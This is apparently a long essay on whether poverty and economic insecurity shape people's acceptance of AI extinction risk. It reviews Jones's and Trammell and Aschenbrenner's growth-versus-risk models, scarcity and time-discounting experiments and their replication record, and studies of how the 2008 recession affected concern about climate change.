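Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth from AI. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Using AI for another year is worth it as long as v(c) is below the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 here. For Americans, v starts at 6. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, so society should use AI for 4.5 years and then stop, after a total extinction risk of 4%. With γ = 1, v rises so slowly that society should continue for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, at a one-in-three risk of extinction.

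At a 2% annual risk the limit falls to 5. Americans are already above it, so they should not use AI at all, whatever γ is. But with γ = 2, a person on half the average American consumption starts at 2.5 and would want AI to run until her consumption reached 86% of today's average. Jones concludes more generally that people in the poorest countries, and Americans on low incomes, should be more willing than rich people to gamble with their lives for higher living standards.

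In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. In return, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, or consumption immediately becomes infinite. In some versions, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting in each case, according to Jones's calculations.

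| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption is worth little more than fast growth. Utility is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, which can never exceed 7, and the average American is already at 6. Longer lives justify a far larger risk than higher consumption does, because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first.

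Longer lives also shrink the gap between the risks that rich and poor people would accept. Jones did not calculate separate cutoffs for them, but his formula allows it. With γ = 2, if AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, the largest acceptable risk is 14.3% for someone with half the average consumption and 3.6% for someone with twice the average. If AI also halves the death rate, these cutoffs rise to 35.7% and 27.7%. So people's views of the gamble may depend less on their income than on whether they expect AI to cure their diseases.

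Jones's calculations treat a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying either way. They leave out any further harm from extinction itself, which many people would consider most important. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths would accept less risk at every income.

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), moves from accepting the risk to paying to reduce it. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger arises within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on prevention, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP was justified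 even with no weight given to future generations. With an income elasticity of 1, a country a quarter as rich would pay a quarter as much per person, or the same share of its GDP.

### Rich and poor societies

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same reasoning to whole societies over time. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which its technology is powerful enough to destroy it but it is not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety.

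In their model, a society with technology level A can consume up to A. It consumes a fraction x of that and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly chance of catastrophe is

δ = δ̄·A<sup>α</sup>·x<sup>β</sup>

where δ̄ is a constant, α is positive and β is larger than both α and 1. Better technology raises the risk, and giving up consumption lowers it by more. A planner who cares about present and future consumption chooses x each year. While people are poor, the planner sets x = 1 and the risk climbs with technology. At some level of wealth the planner begins to give up consumption, and eventually the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution. In their words, "Safety is a luxury."

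Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses γ = 1.5 and a yearly risk of 0.1% today. The risk rises for about 25 years and then declines, eventually by just 0.4% a year. In the long run, technology improves by 2% a year but consumption grows by only 0.8%, because society devotes a growing share of what it could consume to safety. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because society would skip ten dangerous years. They chose some of the inputs to make the pattern easy to see, so the figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

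The hopeful result requires γ to be above 1. At 1 or below, the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough and a catastrophe is eventually certain. In the long run, this kind of formula gives the value of life an elasticity above 1 only if γ is above 1, so estimates close to 1 leave the result in doubt. If the risk comes from inventing new technologies rather than living with existing ones, faster progress may raise or lower the total risk. In the latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero.

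A real society may also fail to do what a planner can. Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that the curve may never turn down if countries or companies don't coordinate, or if developers fix an AI's values before people recognise the danger. Public demand for safety may not rise with wealth either, just as demand for government action on climate change did not in the survey by Andre and colleagues.

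### From the model to opinion polls

These models weigh a danger against a reward. YouGov's question mentioned no reward and asked only how concerned people were about extinction. A cleaner on half the average income could be very concerned that AI will end humanity and still want companies to build it, because she needs the extra income more than a surgeon does. The economic argument therefore bears most directly on support for policies that slow AI down. It doesn't explain how likely people think extinction is, since everyone in Jones's models knows the odds.

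People don't know the odds of catastrophe, and disagreement about them can easily outweigh differences in income. With γ = 2, the person at half the average consumption would accept a risk of up to 16.7% to double it, and the person at twice the average would accept up to 3.7%. But if the poorer person thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the richer one thinks it is 2%, only the richer one would take the gamble.

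A bigger problem is that Jones assumes growth lifts everyone's consumption by the same percentage, and many people on low incomes do not expect AI to do that for them. Suppose the cleaner expects AI to raise her consumption by 10%, while the surgeon, who consumes twice the average, expects his to double. Even with γ = 2, the largest risk worth taking is then 3.5% for her and 3.7% for him. If she expects a gain of only 5%, her limit drops to 1.9%, about half of his. The poorer person is then more cautious, although each extra dollar still does her far more good.

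Losing a job can make a person accept more risk from AI or less, depending on what she expects to happen to her income. In the formula, c is a lasting standard of living, so a designer who expects to find work again within a few months should hardly change her mind about AI. If she expects to live on half her old income for good, the risk she would accept in exchange for doubling that lower income rises from 7.7% to 16.7%. But if AI took her job and she expects it to lower her pay in the next one, AI offers her no gain, and on income alone she should accept no risk of catastrophe.

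## Scarcity, poverty and the discounting of the future

Jones's formula assumes that people weigh a year of life against a rise in consumption with equal care, however much money they have. Some researchers think poverty changes how people weigh the two. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argue that being short of something, such as money or time, makes people concentrate on what is urgent and neglect the rest. The economists Johannes Haushofer and Ernst Fehr argue that poverty makes people discount the future more steeply, so a distant gain or loss matters less to them than it would if they were better off.

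Either effect could make poorer people care less about an AI catastrophe, but in different ways. If scarcity has captured the attention of a father who is two months behind on the rent, he hardly ever thinks about AI, though he might be alarmed if he did. If he discounts the future steeply, he can think about a catastrophe at length and still feel that it is too far off to matter. A pollster who asks him about extinction draws his attention to it, so the attention theory mainly predicts that he will give AI a low priority, while steep discounting could lower his concern as well.

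### Attention and the blueberry game

The best-known evidence for the attention theory comes from game experiments that Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir published in 2012. In one, 68 people fired blueberries at targets with a virtual slingshot. "Rich" players had 150 shots, or 15 per level, and "poor" players had 30, or 3 per level. Some players could borrow shots from later levels, losing two future shots for each one borrowed.

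Poor players typically spent 3.2 seconds aiming the first shot of a level, compared with 2.3 seconds for rich players. Among players who could not borrow, the poor also scored more points per shot (2.31 against 1.67). But poor players who could borrow used 24% of their budget by borrowing and scored only 1.77 points per shot, while rich players borrowed 2% and lost nothing by it. Shah and colleagues concluded that scarcity makes people focus on the present problem and neglect future ones, an effect known as tunnelling. They had assigned the budgets at random, so differences in personality or upbringing could not explain the result.

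The rules of the game can explain why poor players scored better per shot than rich players, according to *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026). Each level had only seven targets, which vanished when hit, so later shots earned less. Players averaged 2.81 points on the first shot of a level and 1.80 on the third, and rich players earned 0.69 on the fifteenth. Poor players ran out of shots before reaching the low-scoring ones, so their average was higher. On the first three shots of a level, poor and rich players did about equally well.

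The difference in borrowing has a similar explanation. Players could borrow only after using up their shots for a level, which happened on 45% of levels for poor players and 2% for rich players. When they could borrow, rich players did so every time and poor players 69% of the time.

In a new experiment with 174 players, tho Pesch and colleagues gave everyone the same number of chances to buy insurance. On each of the first ten levels, players could give up shots to insure against a later "drought" that might destroy some of their points. Eight of the ten policies were worth buying and two were not. If scarcity made people neglect the future, poor players should have bought fewer of the good policies. But there was no meaningful difference: poor players bought 4.74 on average and rich players 4.92. Poor players were also less likely to buy the bad policies. This is good evidence that the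 blueberry game never showed neglect of the future. It is weaker evidence about real poverty, since players risked only some points and a better chance in a raffle.

Another of the 2012 results replicated less well. Sixty people played a word-guessing game, and those given fewer guesses then did worse on an attention test, as if the game had tired them more. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated this experiment and 20 other prominent ones for *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. FORRT's public record of replications lists their attempt as a failure, in the entry *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*. The original team, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, also repeated the experiment, for *An exercise in self-replication*, and got a result in the opposite direction.

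A deeper problem is that nobody has defined what lies inside the tunnel. A translator who is losing clients to AI may think about AI every day, because it threatens her income. The theory could predict that she will also think about human extinction, or that worry about her lost clients will crowd it out, depending on whether extinction counts as part of the same problem. Tho Pesch and colleagues point out that without a definition researchers can explain any result afterwards, by placing whatever poor people do well inside the tunnel and whatever they neglect outside it.

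### Money worries and clear thinking

Mullainathan and Shafir also think that money worries leave people with less mental capacity for everything else. Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues tested this in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013). They asked 101 shoppers at a New Jersey mall how they would deal with a car repair, which cost $150 for some and $1,500 for others. While the shoppers thought about it, they solved visual puzzles from an intelligence test and took a test of self-control that required quick responses.

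Poorer and richer shoppers did about equally well when the repair was cheap. When it was expensive, the poorer half did much worse, while the richer half did as well as before. The same pattern appeared when the researchers paid for correct answers, even though this gave people who needed the money more reason to try. It did not appear when the questions used the same numbers but had nothing to do with money, so fear of large numbers does not explain it.

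The researchers then studied 464 sugarcane farmers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, who receive most of their income once a year, at harvest. Before the harvest, 78% had pawned something in the previous 15 days, compared with 4% afterwards. The same farmers solved 4.35 out of ten puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 after it. They also finished a test of self-control faster, in 131 seconds instead of 146. Practice probably didn't cause the improvement, because a separate group of 100 farmers who took the tests for the first time after the harvest solved about as many puzzles as those who had taken them before. Hard physical work probably didn't cause it either, since the gap was about as large for farmers who had already cut their cane but were still waiting for the money. Mani and colleagues put the effects at roughly 13 IQ points, comparable to losing a night's sleep.

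*Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (Carvalho, Meier and Wang, 2016), a larger study of Americans, found no such effect. It surveyed 3,821 people with household incomes below $40,000, randomly assigned to answer shortly before or shortly after payday. Those surveyed before payday typically had about a third less in their bank accounts and had spent 20% to 33% less in the past week, but they did as well as the others on every test of mental ability, including an online version of the self-control test that the farmers took.

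The studies may not contradict each other. An American whose wages arrive on Friday can plan for the shortage before then, while a farmer may spend months in debt. *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, by the scarcity researchers Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, argues that mental strain grows as payday approaches. Still, Carvalho and colleagues had a much larger sample than the mall experiments, and their null result makes it hard to believe that every shortage of cash impairs thinking.

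Neither the shoppers nor the farmers answered questions about distant dangers. Someone who solves fewer puzzles because he is worrying about a debt may think less about an AI catastrophe, but he may also be anxious that month and say he is very concerned about everything.

### Which scarcity results survived

Scarcity became a popular research subject after experiments in 2012, and many studies tried to produce its effects by having people recall or imagine being short of something. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 of these studies in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*. They chose studies that could be run online and came from papers citing the 2012 experiments. They announced their methods in advance and used two and a half times as many participants as the original studies.

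Only 4 of the 20 replications produced a statistically significant effect. The effect was smaller than the original in 16 of them and went in the opposite direction in 6. In three of the four successes, researchers made people feel short of money and then asked them to make decisions about money or shopping. The fourth linked economic insecurity to physical pain. The replications found little sign that feelings of scarcity affected mental ability, opinions of products or well-being.

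*A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023), a letter by Shah, Zhao and two colleagues, objected to the audit. Some of their criticisms led to a 2022 correction by O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues, in which the auditors withdrew and reran one replication that had not used the original materials. They also fixed errors in the analysis of two others, which hardly changed the results. They acknowledged that two of the 20 original studies had found no effect in the first place, so finding none again was not a failure to replicate. A fair estimate of the replication rate is therefore slightly higher than 4 out of 20.

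The audit covers brief online exercises and did not repeat the study of the farmers. Within those limits, the claim that held up best is that feeling short of money changes how people handle money. Concern about an AI catastrophe is not a financial decision, so it is closer to the outcomes that scarcity did not affect.

### What a discount rate does to a distant harm

Shah and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the focus scarcity creates is not short-sightedness and need not mean steeper discounting. The two theories can therefore fail separately, and a person who pays full attention to the future may still give it little weight. Economists usually describe this with a yearly discount rate r. A harm of size A that lies t years away counts today as

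V = A/(1 + r)<sup>t</sup>

At 5% a year, a harm of 100 next year counts as 100/1.05, or about 95. Dividing by 1.05 again gives its weight if it is two years away, and so on. Psychologists often prefer a different formula, called hyperbolic discounting, because it fits many experiments better:

V = A/(1 + kt)

Here k sets how fast the value drops at first, and each further year reduces it by a smaller proportion. The table shows how much a harm of 100 counts under both formulas, for a patient person and an impatient one.

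| Years until the harm | Yearly rate of 5% | Yearly rate of 15% | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78 | 50 | 80 | 57 |
| 10 | 61 | 25 | 67 | 40 |
| 50 | 8.7 | 0.09 | 29 | 12 |

If poorer people discount the future at 15% a year and richer people at 5%, a harm fifty years away matters more than 90 times as much to a richer person as to a poorer one, while a harm five years away matters only 1.6 times as much. The difference should therefore be very large among people who expect an AI catastrophe at the end of the century and modest among those who expect it soon. For the young adults in YouGov's second 2023 poll who thought humanity was likely to end within a decade, steep discounting would be a weak reason not to worry.

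Disagreement about the date can also reverse the order. A bus driver who discounts at 15% and expects a catastrophe in five years gives it a weight of 50, while a lawyer who discounts at 5% and expects it in fifteen years gives it 48. Under the hyperbolic formula, even the gap at fifty years shrinks to a factor of 2.4, so the largest gaps in the table depend on the exponential formula, which people may not follow.

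Economists distinguish a high discount rate from present bias, which is an extra preference for what happens right now. In a simple model, a present-biased person discounts everything that is not immediate by a fixed proportion, say 30%, on top of ordinary discounting. A harm in five years and a harm in fifty years both lose the same extra 30% of their weight. Present bias can therefore explain why someone takes out an expensive loan today, but not why he would ignore the far future more than the near future.

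### Whether poverty makes people impatient

In experiments, poorer people often choose a smaller, sooner payment over a larger, later one. In *On the psychology of poverty* (2014), Haushofer and Fehr cite studies that found this among American households, Ethiopian farmers and people in southern India. These correlations alone can't show that poverty causes impatience, because impatient people save less and may end up poorer as a result.

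One study in Vietnam used rainfall to test whether income affects patience. Rain changes farmers' incomes but presumably doesn't affect their patience in any other way, so if patience varies with the income differences that rain produces, income is probably the cause. Lower incomes did go with steeper discounting. But the assumption could be wrong, because a year of poor rain could affect patience in other ways, for example by making people doubt that a payment promised for next year will arrive.

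Haushofer and Fehr also discuss a more ordinary explanation. A woman who can't pay her electricity bill may take $100 today over $120 next month because she has no other way to keep the lights on. Economists call this lack of cash or credit a liquidity constraint. She may care as much about next month as anyone, and a bank would lend her $100 now for $120 next month if it could do so safely.

The payday study is the best test of that explanation. Carvalho and colleagues asked 1,060 of their participants to divide $500 between an earlier cheque and a later one with interest. When the earlier cheque would go out that day rather than in four weeks, people surveyed before payday put an extra $10.60 into it, compared with those surveyed afterwards. This is present bias, but it shifted only about 2% of the $500. The effect was clear among people without a credit card. Among those with one, it was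 about half as large and not statistically significant.

Carvalho and colleagues then offered participants a choice that didn't involve money, between completing a short survey soon and a longer one a month later. People who were running out of money were no more likely than the others to put the work off. If poverty had made them impatient in general, they should have put it off more often.

The study also found no rise in the ordinary discount rate. People surveyed after payday discounted money at 9.4% a year, and the researchers could rule out a rate more than about one percentage point higher before payday. At those rates, a harm of 100 ten years away would count as 41 after payday and at least 37 before it, a much smaller gap than the one between 61 and 25 in the table. Because everyone in the comparison had a low income and knew that money was coming, it can't show what years of poverty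 do to discounting.

### Losing income

In *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates*, Haushofer and Fehr conclude from their own experiments that a sudden loss may increase impatience more than a low income does. Participants earned money in the laboratory, and some then lost part of it. The researchers set the starting amounts so that those who lost money ended up with as much as those who did not. Those who lost money became more impatient, but people who gained money did not become more patient.

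Haushofer and Fehr's own review proposed that poverty makes people short-sighted by causing stress and unhappiness, but stress and low mood did not account for the impatience in the experiment. Studies of Kenyan farmers in droughts and Swedish workers after a plant closure suggest that poverty does cause stress. There is less evidence that stress makes people discount the future more.

Other studies have found the same response to a loss. In *Stuck in Time* (2016), Bickel, Wilson and colleagues gave 599 online participants a short story about a sudden change in their income. People discounted future money more steeply after imagining a loss and less steeply after imagining a windfall. This is one of the four studies that O'Donnell and colleagues managed to replicate, so it is among the more reliable results in the field, although both the income and the payments were imagined.

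*Adapting temporal preference to scarcity* reports on a large representative sample of Americans surveyed during the pandemic, in late March and early June 2020. People who reported larger losses of income discounted the future more steeply, and people whose finances worsened between the surveys became more impatient. But these people were dealing with other problems that spring, such as illness in the family, and fear and sadness were also associated with steeper discounting.

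One possible reason, according to *Perceived temporal distortions may explain the effect of precarity on intertemporal choices*, is that people who have suffered a financial setback may perceive a delay as longer than it is. Suppose a man discounts the future at 5% per perceived year. If losing his job makes one year feel like two, he will behave as if his annual rate were a little over 10%, although his preferences have not changed. A catastrophe ten years away would feel twenty years away to him.

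Research on poverty and patience suggests that if AI takes people's jobs, some of them will become more impatient for a time, including some who were never poor. How long this lasts is unclear, because the experiments measured impatience within minutes and the pandemic study within months.

### Giving people money

If poverty causes impatience, giving poor people money should make them more patient. Trials of cash transfers can test this because organisers often choose the recipients at random, but most trials have measured other outcomes. In the Kenyan trial that Haushofer and Fehr describe, households received $1,500, $400 or nothing. A year later, recipients were happier, and those who received the larger sum had lower levels of a stress hormone. Of the 25 studies in their review that examined the effects of a rise or fall in poverty, 18 found the expected effect on well-being or stress,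 five found mixed effects and two found none.

A Kenyan government programme for families with orphans and other vulnerable children provides a more direct test. Handa, Martorano and colleagues (2016), in *Time Discounting and Credit Market Access in a Large-Scale Cash Transfer Programme*, asked recipients to choose between sooner and later sums after four years of payments. Overall, recipients were only slightly more willing to wait than families outside the programme. However, inflation had reduced the value of the payments, and the poorest recipients, for whom the money was still substantial, were clearly more willing to wait. Debt relief may have a similar effect. Huang and Zhu (2026), in *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences*, cite a study of low-income households in Singapore that became less present-biased after a charity paid off some of their debts.

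These results fit the idea that money eases a financial constraint at least as well as the idea that it changes how people feel about the future. Someone with savings and no debts can afford to wait for the larger payment.

Huang and Zhu's survey shows how hard it is to separate financial scarcity from short-sightedness. They interviewed 468 people in poor rural counties of south-west China and found that those who felt more short of money reported less ability to plan, which was associated with less patient choices. But their measure of financial scarcity includes statements such as "I do not take future expenses into account". People who agree with that will look both poor and short-sighted, whatever their income. Huang and Zhu also interviewed people only once, so bad planning may have led to the shortage of money rather than the reverse.

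### Patience across countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest international survey of patience, covering about 80,000 people in 76 countries. The survey measured patience partly by asking people to choose between a payment today and a larger one in a year. People in richer countries were on average much more patient, and the correlation between a country's average patience and the logarithm of its GDP per head was about 0.6. But patience varied much more within countries than between them.

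In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) offered choices to 13,629 people in 61 countries, with sums adjusted to local currencies and living standards. Lower-income groups did not discount significantly differently from others, but choices did vary with a country's economic situation, including how unequal it was. Adjusting the sums this way removes one reason for poor people to look impatient, which is that $100 is a larger share of their income.

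Patience thus resembles environmental concern, which also varied strongly with national wealth and weakly with personal income. The country differences may come entirely from factors other than security. Patient people save more and stay in school longer, so having many of them may make a country rich. Inflation and unreliable courts, which are more common in poor countries, also make it sensible to take money now rather than wait.

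In their survey of 125 countries, Andre and colleagues found that people in poorer countries were more willing to make sacrifices for the climate than people in richer ones. If impatience with money made people indifferent to long-term dangers, they should be less willing. Even though poorer countries are more exposed to climate damage, the finding counts against simply inferring people's concern about the future from their patience with money.

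### From small sums to catastrophes

Nearly all the evidence on poverty and patience involves modest sums over weeks or months. Applying it to AI risk assumes that people who would take $100 now over $120 later also worry less about a catastrophe that may kill them in twenty years.

The payday study gives reason to doubt that a person has one discount rate for everything. The people surveyed after payday discounted money at 9.4% a year, but they discounted effort at about 31% a month when choosing between a short survey now and a longer one later. At that monthly rate, a harm one year away would count for about 4% as much as the same harm today. Hardly anyone discounts next year's dangers that heavily, or they would not renew their home insurance. Carvalho and colleagues warn that discount rates may differ from one kind of choice to another.

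Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, asked people to choose between immediate and delayed gains and losses of money, environmental quality and health, with delays of one or ten years. People discounted losses less than gains in all three, and health losses least of all. Discount rates for different kinds of loss were also more closely correlated than rates for gains and losses of the same kind. An AI catastrophe is a loss, and for the people it kills, an extreme loss of health. Experiments on poverty mostly offer people gains, so they probably overstate how much an impatient person would discount such a catastrophe.

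*Fighting Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2021) measured patience and donations to a climate charity in a large representative sample of US adults, and found that more patient people gave more. Altruism and moral values also predicted donations. This study comes closest to linking patience with concern about a long-term problem, but donations measure willingness to pay, not worry. A similar study of AI would have to ask people how they choose between sooner and later payments, when they expect a catastrophe, how likely they think it is and how much it worries them. Without the question about timing, a researcher could mistake someone who thinks the danger is far off for someone who doesn't care about the future.

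The evidence for the liquidity constraint suggests that a shortage of cash could reduce support for AI safety laws that raise people's immediate costs without reducing their concern about the danger, which is not the effect scarcity theory predicts. A woman who takes a smaller sum now because her electricity bill is due has no similar reason to say she is unconcerned about extinction, since that wouldn't help her pay the bill. But she would have good reason to oppose a safety law that raised her costs this month, even if she worried about the danger as much as her richer neighbour and expected it just as soon.

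## What recessions do to concern about climate change

A recession makes millions of people less secure within months, without changing their upbringing or the country they live in. Recessions are therefore better than comparisons of rich and poor countries for testing whether money worries make people less concerned about distant dangers. Climate change is the best-studied case. Pollsters asked about it before and after the 2008 recession, during the COVID-19 pandemic and during the price rises that followed.

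### A limited supply of worry

In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have a limited stock of emotional resources for coping with bad events, which recovers with time. That would explain why many people prefer to get two pieces of bad news on different days. The psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to the environment. Her "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that when people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. The rival view, which *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* calls affect generalisation, is that worry about one threat spreads to related ones.

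A warehouse worker who hears that his site may close could stop reading about climate change, or stop voting on it, and still be as worried about it as before. Only a fall in worry would support the finite pool of worry hypothesis. Falls in priority partly result from limits on how many issues people can name. If a poll lets voters name two top issues and more of them name jobs, other issues must get fewer mentions, even if nobody feels differently about them.

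Positive correlations between worries across people do not refute the hypothesis either. *Psycho-social factors associated with climate distress, hope and behavioural intentions* asked 517 young UK residents how often they worried about eight subjects, and every pair of worries was positively correlated. The correlation of climate worry was 0.14 with worry about personal finances and 0.27 with worry about the economy. But some people worry more than others in general. Suppose Ann worries for two hours a week and Ben for ten, and each splits the time evenly between money and the climate. Ben worries more than Ann about both subjects. If Ann's rent goes up and her total stays at two hours, any extra time she spends worrying about money must come out of the time she spends worrying about the climate. The hypothesis is about changes within a person, so testing it requires data over time.

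### Unemployment and opinion after 2008

American concern about climate change fell sharply around the time of the recession. Gallup found that 26% of Americans worried about it "a great deal" in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010, according to Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change*. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from about 71% in 2008 to 57% in 2010, according to *Public opinion on climate change driven by political cues rather than economics*, from NCEL, an organisation of environmentally minded state legislators.

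The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen tested whether the recession lowered concern about climate change by comparing states such as Nevada, where unemployment rose sharply, with states such as North Dakota, where it hardly rose. In *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* (2011), they found that when a state's unemployment rate went up, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, people were also less likely to think that global warming was happening, and less likely to support policies against it, where unemployment had risen.

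Comparing states helps to rule out events that affected the whole country equally, such as a change of president. The search results are weak evidence about worry. Google reports how popular a term is relative to all searches, so if people who have lost their jobs search more for work online, the share of searches about global warming falls even if as many people look it up as before. The survey results measure opinion more directly, but each survey used a different sample of people.

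In 2012, the political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal analysed more than thirty years of American polls and concluded that insecurity about jobs was the most likely cause of the decline in concern about climate change after 2008. They argued that party politics, biased news coverage and the weather could not explain why the decline was so sudden. They found a similar pattern in Europe, where American party politics can hardly explain a fall in concern. They predicted that concern would recover once the labour market did. In a later review, *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, they present economic risk as an explanation that complements partisanship. They report that concern follows the business cycle, while a person's own income and job status matter less.

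*The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions* (Benegal, 2018) found that Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to believe that humans cause climate change. But in both parties, people who felt at economic risk, or who lived where unemployment had risen, were more likely to deny this. The result for local unemployment is stronger evidence, because a pessimist may report more economic risk than an optimist in the same job.

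Unemployment explains Gallup's figures less well than it first seems to. It averaged about 5.5% in 2004 and 9.6% in 2010, yet almost the same share of Americans worried a great deal in both years. Worry peaked in 2007, shortly after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and in the year he and the UN's climate panel won the Nobel Peace Prize. Part of the later decline may have been the end of an unusual burst of interest.

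People who lost their jobs can't account for much of the fall in belief either. The unemployment rate rose from about 7% in late 2008 to about 10% in early 2010, an increase equal to about 2% of adults. If all of them had stopped believing in global warming, the national figure would have dropped by about 2 points, but it dropped by 14. Most of the people who changed their minds must have been in work or outside the labour force. The recession may have frightened them too, but they were also following the news.

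### Party leaders and the press

Climate change became a more partisan subject in the United States in the same years. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, with almost no Republican votes. The new Tea Party movement took up opposition to such laws, and in November hackers published emails from climate scientists that sceptics presented as proof of fraud. A fall in concern in 2009 could be due to the recession or to any of these events.

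Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly measure of public concern. Because pollsters word their questions differently, the measure is based on how answers changed when a pollster repeated the same question. The researchers then tested whether concern followed extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, the work of campaign groups or cues from political leaders, while allowing for the state of the economy.

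Political cues and the economy had the largest effects. News coverage also mattered, but it largely followed the other two. Extreme weather had no effect, and scientific information had very little. So the study is good evidence that politicians shape concern, but it is not evidence against the recession as a cause.

Brulle and colleagues had only 36 quarters of data, covering nine years in which many of the series were trending. When they added the previous quarter's concern to the model, none of the other factors remained statistically significant. They left this control out of their main results, arguing that it can hide real effects when the other variables trend. That is a reasonable choice, but the conclusion depends on it, and statisticians disagree about whether it is right.

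### The same people before and after

Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz used a survey of Americans from October 2008 and reinterviewed 1,043 of the same people in 2011. They knew how much each person said the recession had affected them, and they had local house prices and county employment figures from employers' unemployment insurance filings. This let them test whether people who were hit harder, or whose neighbourhoods were, changed their minds about climate change more than others did.

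They found little evidence that this happened, either for belief that climate change was happening or for the priority people gave to climate policy. According to NCEL, changes in belief did follow the environmental voting record of the person's representative in Congress. People whose representative's record worsened between 2008 and 2011 tended to become more sceptical.

This is the best evidence available on how hardship affects an individual's views of climate change, but it has weaknesses. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed three weeks before the first interviews, so many people were probably already frightened. Fewer than half of those eligible for the second interview took part, and people who had lost their homes may have been harder to find. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz checked whether this dropout affected the results and concluded that it did not.

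The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect of losing a job. If 100 of the 1,043 had lost their jobs and a fifth of people gave different answers in 2008 and 2011, the margin of error on the difference between job losers and everyone else would be about 9 points. The county figures are more useful because they cover everyone in the sample and contain little error.

The finding about politicians is hard to interpret because a representative's voting record usually changes a great deal only when someone else wins the seat. Republicans gained 63 House seats in November 2010, and voters in those districts may have turned against climate policy first and then elected someone who agreed with them. The recession probably also helped Republicans win, so it may have lowered belief in climate change by changing who represented a district. A study that treats political cues as an alternative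 explanation to the economy would miss that effect.

### Why the studies disagree

A simple model shows what each kind of study can detect. Suppose the concern of person i in year t is

y<sub>it</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> + β·h<sub>it</sub> + δ·N<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

Here a<sub>i</sub> stands for everything about the person that doesn't change, such as upbringing, h<sub>it</sub> is hardship in their own life or area, N<sub>t</sub> is the state of the national economy and ε<sub>it</sub> covers everything else. Subtracting a person's first answer from their second gives

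Δy<sub>i</sub> = β·Δh<sub>i</sub> + δ·ΔN + Δε<sub>i</sub>

The fixed traits a<sub>i</sub> have dropped out, but the term δ·ΔN is the same for everyone. With only two interviews, a panel (a survey that returns to the same people) can't separate this term from the effects of other nationwide events between them, such as the election of Barack Obama. It can estimate β, the effect of a person's own or local hardship, but not δ, the effect of a bad national economy on everyone.

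Scruggs and Benegal's long series and the quarterly measure built by Brulle and colleagues mainly reflect δ, mixed with the effects of other national events. They can therefore show an effect of the economy where the panel shows none, and both results can be correct. A teacher with a secure job may hear about layoffs every evening and change her mind as much as a neighbour who was laid off. Inglehart and Norris described something similar for populist parties, which gained support as security fell, although voters' own finances were a weak predictor of that support.

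The studies by Kahn and Kotchen and by Benegal are harder to reconcile with the panel, since they too compare places where unemployment rose by different amounts. The results may differ because surveys that interview new people each time compare groups that differ in unmeasured ways. To test for this in their own data, Mildenberger and Leiserowitz compared an estimate based only on changes within each person with one that also used differences between people. The two should have been similar if unmeasured traits were unimportant, but the difference between them was statistically significant for both belief in climate change (p < 0.001) and its priority (p = 0.026).

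Panels can also miss real effects. If people misreport how badly a recession hurt them, error makes up a larger share of the change between two answers than of either answer alone, which makes a real effect look smaller. But this can't explain the null result for county employment, which is well measured. The psychologists Jon Krosnick and Bo MacInnis, who used surveys of different people each time, also found that opinion changed no differently between 2010 and 2012 in states that the recession hit hard than in other states.

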